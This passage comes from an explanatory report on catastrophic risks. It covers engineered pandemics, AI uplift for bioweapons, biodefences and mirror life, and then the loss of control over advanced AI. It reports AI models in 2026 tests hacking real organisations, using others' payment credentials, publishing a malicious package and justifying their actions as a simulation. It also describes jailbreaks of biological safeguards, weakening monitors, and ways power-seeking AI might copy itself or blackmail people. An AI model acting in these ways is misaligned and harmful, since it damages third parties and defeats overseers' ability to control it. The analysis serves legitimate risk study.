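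Isolation can work even against a highly contagious disease. In 1918 American Samoa closed its harbours to infected ships and had no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its population. Island governments would have to act before the first infected traveller arrived, which would be difficult if the disease spread widely before causing symptoms. As with nuclear war, a permanent collapse of civilization is harder to rule out than extinction, although a pandemic would leave buildings, machines and farmland intact.

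### Three models of the risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the existential risk in three ways. The table converts their results to a risk per century, except for the survey estimate, which covers the period up to 2100.

| Model | Existential risk |
|---|---|
| Survey of people at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk | 1 in 50 |
| Research on potential pandemic pathogens | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
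| Extrapolation from past terrorist attacks | 1 in 7,000 |
| Extrapolation from past wars | 1 in 20,000 |

The survey's figure is the median answer to a question about extinction from an engineered pandemic. It includes the risk from whatever respondents thought future technology would make possible. But the survey was informal, and people who attend such a conference are likely to be unusually worried.

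The research model starts from a detailed study for the US government, which put the annual chance that an accident in American research of this kind would cause a pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause an existential catastrophe:

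0.00002 × 2 × 4 × 0.0001 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ a year

for the lower end, and 8 × 10⁻⁷ for the upper. They call the final factor somewhat arbitrary. If it were 1 in 100, every result would be a hundred times higher.

The extrapolations use a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, that factor is about three. If there is one attack a year and one in ten of those that kill 5 billion people leads to extinction, the annual risk is

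(5,000,000,000)⁻⁰·⁵ × 0.1 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁶

The estimate's main weakness is that it extrapolates far beyond the evidence. The 2001 anthrax letters, the best-known recent biological attack in the United States, killed five people, and the formula extends the pattern to an attack a billion times deadlier. Over that range, a small error in the exponent greatly changes the result. An exponent of 0.6 instead of 0.5 would make the estimate about nine times lower.

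The estimates differ mainly because the models measure different things. The research model covers a single source of pandemics, and the extrapolations are based on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. None of these three calculations accounts for technology that makes weapons much easier to build. Such technology is the main reason for the survey's higher figure and Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. The low figures are therefore better read as estimates of the risk if biotechnology stopped advancing.

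Later forecasts still disagree. In the XPT, the median probability that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100 was 4% among superforecasters and 10.25% among experts, according to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024). The XPT's extinction figures for pathogens come from a brief separate survey, because the organizers feared that months of open discussion might spread dangerous ideas, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk*.

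The choice of model affects how much governments should spend. Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider a programme that costs $250 billion over a century, brings all countries' health systems up to minimum standards and lowers the existential risk by 1% of its value. Discounting future benefits by 5% a year, they find that the programme costs between $1,300 and $52,000 per year of life saved if the survey is right, which compares well with ordinary medical care in rich countries. With the other models, it costs at least $190,000 per year of life saved. These estimates leave out the programme's much larger effect on everyday outbreaks.

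### How AI changes experts' estimates

More recent studies estimate the risk of a much smaller event. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study gives the experts' median answers.

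| Assumption about AI | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under these safeguards, AI companies would keep their strongest models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Laws in the major economies would require companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together these measures would remove about 90% of the increase.

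The estimates are not very consistent. An AI that lets half of untrained people make a live virus is surely more dangerous than one that scores well on a test, yet the experts assigned the second a slightly higher risk. Most of them also thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

If the experts had meant their answer literally, they should then have put the risk at around 1.5%. A later survey suggests that people did not raise their estimates that much. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3's result. The median estimate for a similar event was still 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

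*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* bases its estimate on a model that uses past cases and expert opinion. If AI let an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also gave attackers significant help with planning, the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. That increase would cause about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of 2 million deaths per epidemic. This is about the scale of a bad influenza pandemic and less than 1/400 of the threshold for a global catastrophe.

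### What AI models can do for people without training

Parry and colleagues had asked their forecasters to predict the results of an experiment that was then under way. In that experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks like those involved in making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with some safety filters switched off. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish them.

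The AI group did better on parts of the work. On one basic task, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Only nine people in the trial finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It provides much stronger evidence against a large one, at least for the models of mid-2025.

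AI's benefit to novices is much clearer on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the odds of a non-expert writing a workable plan for one virology procedure were 4.7 times higher with AI than with the internet alone. Manual skill probably explains much of the difference between these results and those of the laboratory trial. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, and the models often gave wrong answers that beginners could not recognize as wrong.

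After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial showed that AI made success five times as likely.

Models have improved considerably since then. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and reports that the model outscored every human expert on tests of knowledge, and that its results on practical computer tasks were strong but less conclusive. In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources.

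Anthropic assessed the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, against two thresholds in September. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The company could not rule this out, so it applies the corresponding protections. A model reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 cannot. Expert testers found that it produced few original ideas, overstated what its plans could achieve and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, points out that this conclusion depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. Such tests are slow to repeat, and new models appear every few months.

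None of these reports contains a newer laboratory trial of beginners that is as large as the 2025 one. So on current evidence, AI gives untrained people a great deal of knowledge, but how much practical ability it gives them is unknown. People with some training may gain more, because they can spot wrong answers.

In two of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, six months apart, the time its testers needed to get past a leading model's biological safeguards rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours, but they still succeeded with every system they tested. The institute also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were only four to eight months behind proprietary ones. This short lag weakens the safeguards in the experts' forecasts, which assumed that the most capable models would stay proprietary.

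Safeguards can also block ordinary users' harmless questions about health. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update after which the system diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model.

### Finding an outbreak early

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with databases of known organisms, whereas ordinary tests look for one pathogen at a time. Doctors can use it to identify a disease they don't recognize in a patient. Regular sequencing of wastewater or airport air could reveal a new pathogen before anyone had symptoms, because the number of copies of its genes would grow exponentially from one sample to the next.

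If infections double every five days, a system ten times as sensitive will detect the outbreak about 17 days sooner, since cases take 3.3 doublings to grow tenfold. Reading ten times as much genetic material is one way to gain that sensitivity, but it costs more. If a daily sample cost $3,000 to collect and analyse, a network of 200 sites would cost about $220 million a year.

The evidence comes from pilot schemes rather than randomized trials. Doctors at St Thomas' Hospital in London have used the method to identify lung infections within a day. This shows that the method can help individual patients, but not that a wastewater network would detect an unfamiliar pathogen among thousands of harmless microbes without too many false alarms.

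### Cleaning indoor air

Filters remove particles that carry pathogens, and germicidal ultraviolet light damages the pathogens' genetic material. Conventional ultraviolet lamps can harm skin and eyes, so engineers usually aim them at the air near the ceiling. Far-ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength and barely penetrates the outer layer of skin, so it may be safe to shine directly into occupied rooms. But it can produce ozone, which irritates the lungs, so rooms with these lamps still need ventilation.

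Germicidal ultraviolet lamps have worked well in experiments. In a room-sized chamber at the University of Leeds, in England, far-ultraviolet lamps cut airborne bacteria by about 98% within five minutes. In a hospital in Peru, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. About 35% of the animals breathing untreated air became infected, compared with fewer than 10% when conventional ultraviolet lamps were on.

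Trials with people have been less encouraging. Researchers put germicidal lamps in four Australian care homes and switched them on and off in different areas by random assignment. In the main analysis, reported in 2025, residents had slightly fewer respiratory infections with the lamps on, but the difference was not statistically significant. A secondary analysis found a modest reduction.

The result is less surprising than it looks, because lamps protect people only in the rooms that have them. Suppose an infected person passes a disease to three others on average, and that better air cuts transmission in treated rooms by five sixths. If half of all transmission happens in those rooms, each case still leads to

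3 × (1 − 0.5 × 5/6) = 1.75

new cases, and the epidemic keeps growing. To bring the number down to one, the treated rooms would have to account for 80% of transmission. A trial in a few buildings may therefore find little benefit even if equipping nearly all of them would stop an epidemic.

A portable filter for one room costs a few hundred dollars, and far-ultraviolet lamps cost from several hundred to a few thousand dollars each. Ord hopes that clean air will do for public health what clean water did in the nineteenth century. He points out that COVID-19 spread very little on aircraft, which already filter their air well.

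### Masks and fast vaccines

A close-fitting respirator filters out at least 95% of the particles that are hardest to catch, though air can leak around the edges. The largest randomized trial of masks covered about 340,000 adults in Bangladesh. Promoting masks raised the share of people who wore them properly from 13% to 42% and cut symptomatic COVID-19 by about 9%. In a Danish trial with 6,000 people, 1.8% of those advised to wear surgical masks were infected, compared with 2.1% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

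Both trials tested the effect of encouraging people to wear masks, which is weaker than the effect of wearing one all the time. People would have a stronger reason to wear one if a disease killed half of those it infected. The most important users would be the workers who supply food, water and electricity. Buying a $30 reusable respirator for each of 50 million such workers would cost $1.5 billion.

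Vaccines have much better trial evidence. In a trial of the Pfizer vaccine with about 43,000 people, 8 in the vaccine group developed COVID-19, compared with 162 in the placebo group. Several COVID-19 vaccines were ready within a year; according to Ord, the previous record was ten years. The United States alone spent more than $10 billion on the effort. International planners now aim to have a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

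If infections in an uncontrolled epidemic double every five days, one case becomes about a million in 100 days. Other measures would have to slow the spread while scientists developed the vaccine and factories produced it. A deliberately designed pathogen might also resist the first vaccine, which is partly why Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that better health systems would prevent 20% of ordinary biological deaths but only 1% of the existential risk.

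### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can screen orders by comparing each one with the genes of dangerous pathogens and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. Some screening software is free, so the main cost is the time staff spend on suspicious orders. But a company that skips the checks can offer lower prices and faster delivery, which is an argument for making screening compulsory.

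No trial can measure how many attacks screening prevents. The forecasts for 2028 suggest that experts expect it to help, but they do not fully separate its effect from the effect of AI safeguards. Screening also depends on recognizing dangerous sequences. Anthropic tests whether its models can evade such checks, and found that Mythos 5.1 could not do so reliably.

### Ord's four tests

Ord lists four features that make a protective technology especially attractive: it works on many pathogens, including new ones; it requires little change in behaviour; it helps against everyday diseases; and it is not dual-use, so research on it helps defenders without helping attackers. He had sequencing and clean air in mind, but these features can also be used to judge the other defences.

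| Defence | New pathogens | Little change in behaviour | Everyday benefit | Not dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metagenomic sequencing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Filtration and ultraviolet light | Yes, if airborne | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Masks | Yes, if airborne | No | Some | Yes |
| Fast vaccines | After a delay | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| DNA screening | Poorly | Yes | Little | Mostly |

Filtration and ultraviolet light do best on these tests, although the trial evidence for them is weaker than for vaccines. The tests measure how widely useful a defence would be if it worked, so they can't replace evidence that it does. DNA screening does worst, but it is the only one of the five defences that could stop an attack before it began. Vaccine research is partly dual-use because it involves studying how pathogens escape immunity.

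Everyday benefits give people a reason to pay for a defence before a catastrophe. For example, an office can filter its air to reduce colds every winter. Spending on defences against catastrophe stayed weak even after COVID-19. According to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, work on the most severe biological risks receives a relatively small share of health security funding.

### Mirror bacteria, a danger that does not exist yet

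Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made a mirror cell, but chemists can already make some mirror molecules, which could be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

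*Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024 by the biologist Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues, warned that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognize many bacteria by the shape of their molecules, so they might largely fail to respond to mirror bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators would struggle to digest them. An escaped strain might therefore spread through soil and water and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. Adamala had worked towards making mirror cells before she became concerned about them. She and her colleagues thought that creating mirror bacteria was at least a decade away.

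Mirror bacteria might starve or grow too slowly to do harm, because most nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for them. Adamala and colleagues reply that some simple nutrients are identical to their mirror images. They may also overestimate how helpless immune systems would be, since some defences do not depend on handedness. Experiments on mirror molecules can safely test parts of both arguments, but only a living mirror cell could settle them completely, and the warning is meant to stop anyone from making one.

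Researchers also disagree about where mirror-life research should stop. A ban on mirror cells alone would allow medical research on mirror molecules to continue, but it might come too late if scientists had already completed most of the steps towards making a cell. A broader ban would be safer but would prevent more of the useful research.

There is no record from which to calculate the probability of a catastrophe caused by mirror bacteria. The risk is the product of the chances that someone creates a mirror bacterium, that it escapes, and that it then spreads and kills on a vast scale, and no one can reliably estimate any of these. People can still decide whether to pursue mirror bacteria without a reliable estimate. Mirror cells have few known benefits that mirror molecules could not provide more safely, and no industry depends on them yet, so little would be lost by giving them up. By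 contrast, nuclear weapons and gain-of-function research already had powerful supporters by the time most people heard about their dangers. However, warning people this early also draws attention to the idea.

Scientists have moved quickly towards agreement on mirror life. At a meeting in Asilomar, California, in February 2025, many participants said that nobody should create it unless research convincingly showed that it would be safe. UNESCO's bioethics committee later recommended a worldwide moratorium. Neither recommendation is binding. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop any organism as a weapon, but it does not forbid peaceful research that could end in an accident.

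The convention also has no inspectors. Millett and Snyder-Beattie reported that in 2017 its support office had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the organization that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had more than 450 posts and a budget of about $77 million.

If a mirror bacterium escaped, filters and masks would stop it as well as they stop ordinary bacteria. Vaccines and genetic tests would need new methods, because existing methods rely on molecules of the usual handedness. Filters could protect people indoors, but not crops or forests.

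## Misuse and loss of control of advanced AI

Unlike a virus, an advanced AI system might plan how to get around the people trying to stop it. There is no record of past AI catastrophes, so estimates of the danger depend heavily on argument. Published figures for the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century range from about 0.1% to more than 75%.

### Three routes to catastrophe

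Misuse occurs when people deliberately use AI to do harm, and the system may work exactly as they intend. They might use it to design a pathogen or attack power grids and banks. A small group could also use AI to seize power and keep it, because a government with automated surveillance and weapons would depend less on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. The result could be an inescapable dystopia, which counts as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition even if nobody dies. Extinction through misuse is less likely because few people want it, although an attack could do far more damage than the attacker planned.

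In a loss of control, AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend, and people can no longer correct or stop them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts this with a nuclear accident, because AI systems could actively resist efforts to contain them, while radioactive contamination is only hard to clean up.

People could also lose their influence gradually, without any disaster. Companies and governments might hand decisions to AI one at a time because it was faster or cheaper, and their competitors would have to do the same. Eventually people might depend on these systems too much to take the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone would not cause this, since people could keep the right to overrule a system and the means to replace it. The loss would be existential only if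 it were permanent, which could happen even if people stayed healthy and prosperous.

Extinction is harder to explain than severe harm. A financial collapse or a regional war would leave most people alive, and humans live in many places and circumstances. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts extinction must show why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail, and that evidence for one step in the chain is not evidence for the rest. Unlike a virus or a nuclear winter, hostile AI systems could keep pursuing the survivors. But they would need electricity, chips and repairs, all of which people supply today.

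### How people could lose control

The argument for loss of control starts with training. Developers shape a modern AI system's aims by rewarding behaviour that scores well on some measure, rather than by writing the aims in directly, and the system may learn something other than what they wanted. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent whose developers rewarded it for minimizing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the tomatoes. An agent can learn the wrong aim even when the reward is well chosen. One that had learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

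Thorstad replies that small errors like these are a long way from catastrophe. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, meaning its aims differ from the ones people want it to have, but it would hardly be dangerous. To be dangerous, a system would have to give far too little weight to humanity's disempowerment, or value something else enough to outweigh it. The known examples mostly involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

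This is good evidence against the old fear that a machine would follow instructions too literally. It is much weaker evidence about what a powerful system would do, because a system can describe the right action without taking it. A system with dangerous aims would also have a reason to give the same reassuring answer.

The next step in the argument is that most aims are easier to achieve with money, computing power and continued operation. A system trying to prove theorems, for example, cannot prove any after someone switches it off. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of it in 2021. They defined power as the ability to reach valuable future states, and argued that under most possible reward functions it is best to keep options open, which a shutdown would prevent.

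Thorstad objects that people often decline to pursue things that would be useful to them. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Very few people seek power when doing so would greatly harm others, and fewer still seek permanent control over humanity. He concludes that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems show that AI systems would seek such control.

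Thorstad's objection is strong against the claim that almost any capable AI would try to take over. But Carlsmith's argument requires only that some deployed systems try, and many organizations may deploy them. Thorstad's own restraint also comes from his other values. An AI system would show similar restraint only if training had given it similar values, so this objection depends on his first one.

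In the last step, a capable system could resist correction. Carlsmith lists ways it might gain power, such as copying itself to other computers, stealing money, paying or blackmailing people to work for it, and developing weapons. It might also behave well for years after release and seek power only once its chance of success was high enough.

Carlsmith does not think an AI system that tried to take power would necessarily succeed. Science and manufacturing take time, workers and laboratories, however intelligent the system directing them is. He thinks smaller failures may well come first, such as systems that steal money or seize infrastructure, and that people may contain them. Companies could then recall products, and governments could pass laws or agree on worldwide bans. Accidents led several countries to build fewer nuclear power stations, and scientists have largely refrained from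 cloning humans.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is far more pessimistic in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He doubts that AI will ever be able to do trillions of dollars of damage without also being able to cause an existential catastrophe. Even if there were such warnings, he expects people would keep deploying risky systems, much as governments did not ban gain-of-function research after COVID-19. Carlsmith agrees that corrections could come too late if AI research becomes automated and progress speeds up.

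### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. He estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
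| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

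Multiplying the probabilities gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Neither figure includes misuse, or catastrophes in which AI systems do not seek power.

Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on the exact number. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, chose his own probabilities before seeing Carlsmith's. He reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%.

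If companies have already built the systems in the first premise, and plainly have reasons to do so, the first two figures become 100%. The result then rises to 9.9% if the other four figures stay the same. Those four might change, because an early arrival leaves less time for safety research but also gives researchers real systems to study.

Soares used a shorter version of the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, for a combined probability of 77%. Carlsmith's figures for the same premises are 65%, 35% and 20%. They differ only modestly on whether such systems will exist by 2070, and disagree mainly about how hard it is to make the systems safe and whether people could contain unsafe ones.

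Soares thinks that a long list of premises makes the estimate too low, because people hesitate to call any single step almost certain. Someone with no idea might answer 50% to every question. With three premises, that person would put the risk at 12.5%, and with six, at 1.6%. The same habit can make an estimate too high if the questions are about what humanity needs to survive. If three things all have to go right, the same person would put the risk at 87.5%, and if six do, at 98.4%.

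People may also forget to revise the probabilities of later steps in light of earlier ones. Suppose there is an even chance that those who worry about AI are right in general. If they are right, each of two steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, and if they are wrong, each has a 10% chance. Considered alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives a 25% chance of both. But if the first step happened, it would be evidence that the worriers were right, and the chance of the second would rise to 82%, so the correct chance of both is 41%.

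Carlsmith replies that some predictions do need many things to be true, and that a shorter argument can hide several of them inside one premise. He also says his own figure might be too high, because detailed pictures of the future usually turn out to be wrong and most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. Multiplying the probabilities is sound if they are right, but nobody can check them, so the method is mainly useful here for showing where two people disagree.

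### What surveys of experts measure

A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares (2026) in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high estimates. The question specified no time frame, and the answers predate most of the AI systems now in use, so they are better evidence of what researchers thought in 2023 than of the risk today.

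Kestin and Soares asked a similar question of people who came to hear Soares speak at Harvard in March 2026. The average answer beforehand was 50.5%, which is unsurprising for an audience that chose to attend a talk about extinction. About an hour later it was 56.9%. Answers rose by an average of 12 percentage points among people who had known little about the subject, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. Newcomers' estimates seem easy to change, which is a reason not to read much into polls of the general public.

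*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts thought that if governments and companies continued their current practices, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome within five years. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or designing weapons. With practical safety measures, they still put the chance above 10% for five of the risks and above 5% for all 24.

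These numbers are much higher than LEAP's 0.3% for a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2030, but they cover very different events. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths as catastrophic, whereas a global catastrophe in LEAP's sense would kill about 830 million people. They also counted grave damage to things like democracy, and financial losses of more than $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina, which did about $160 billion of damage, would have met the financial threshold. They describe the results as a summary of experts' beliefs, not as measured frequencies. The study supports the view that AI could soon do serious harm, but its figures contain almost no information about extinction.

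### Why worried experts and sceptics stayed apart

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 experts worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy and other members of the effective altruism community had recommended the worried experts. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert 31.

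| Question | Worried experts | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance that by 2100 AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields | 88% | 90% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Chance that AI will do severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

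The figures are medians. "Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy. A future in which many people lived comfortably under AI control would not count, although it would in Carlsmith's estimate. "Severe harm" in the last row was much broader and included the death of half the population or very low human well-being.

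The worried experts had started at 25% and the sceptics at 0.10%, so neither group moved far. Some of the experts who lowered their estimates credited policymakers' attention to AI after the release of GPT-4 rather than the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarize the other's arguments accurately, so misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement well.

The table shows that they also agreed about the arrival of powerful AI, but they disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics expected AI to take much longer to go far beyond human ability in every field. They thought systems would less often develop aims that could lead to extinction, that killing everyone would remain difficult, and that society would respond better to the danger. These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments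 with many steps. The worried experts thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

The participants searched for questions that would be answered before 2030 and might settle their disagreement. One of the best they found was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would report that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. The answer is expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Most of the disagreement is therefore likely to last into the 2030s, unless something happens that neither group thought to ask about.

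The sceptics took the risk more seriously than their 0.12% forecast suggests. One considered a 1% risk high, and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years are also fairly close, so much of their disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous.

### What AI models did during tests in 2026

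In July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. In August it identified a fourth incident, from January. In each test, Anthropic had given a model a fictional scenario and asked it to break into another computer and retrieve a secret. The instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access.

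In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email address to register, so it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use other people's payment credentials to buy a phone number. When that failed, it found a free email service. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

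Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a simulation. Anthropic at first largely accepted these statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It changed its assessment after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it mostly continued until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their task recklessly.

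The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realized that the internet was real, although it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

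Other organizations have had similar experiences. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

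These incidents support the first step of the argument for loss of control by showing that capable language models, and not only simple game-playing agents, can pursue a task in ways their makers did not intend. This weakens Thorstad's reply that such models understand morality well enough to avoid the old mistakes. Mythos 5 also gave a small example of the second step when it looked for money to help with its task. But Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned exercises, no cooperation between models and no attempts to evade oversight, and none of the models tried to gain lasting power.

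The evidence on the third step is mixed. People eventually found the incidents and tightened security. Anthropic also reports that its new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably catch this kind of behaviour. However, the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and a different monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the attack as a simulation.

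Monitoring also seems to be getting harder. Developers commonly use one AI model to check another's actions and written reasoning, which works only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported on 2 December 2026 that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some have weakened faster than the institute expected. Weaker monitoring makes a serious failure more likely to go unnoticed, but it does not show that current models have dangerous aims to hide.

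The incidents are therefore a reason to raise estimates of the risk from AI, particularly for sceptics who were waiting for real examples. However, they do not demonstrate every step towards an existential catastrophe. Breaking into a company's database is very far from overpowering every government, and Anthropic's account does not describe a system that copies itself and avoids shutdown, which is the sceptics' test.

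### Insiders who see a high and near risk

Some people who work on AI think the danger is large and near. The columnist Tim Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who in September 2026 put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, called 10% "not unreasonable", but said nobody really knows how to estimate it sensibly. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

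Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk over the next decade is about 1% a year. The sceptics' 0.12%, if spread evenly from 2023 to 2100, would be less than 0.002% a year. Hubinger's annual figure is more than 600 times as high, even though it covers only extinction.

Insiders can study models before release, so they may learn of failures months before the public does. But safety researchers, like the XPT's experts, were probably more worried than most people to begin with. Harford also notes that dramatic predictions attract attention, which AI companies already get a lot of. Attention is a less likely motive for Hinton, who resigned from Google in 2023 and warned that the technology was becoming more dangerous. The estimate also depends on how governments would react and how hard it is to kill people in remote places, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of either.

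The sceptics have a weakness of their own, since the XPT's superforecasters also expected slow change and badly underestimated AI progress.

### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

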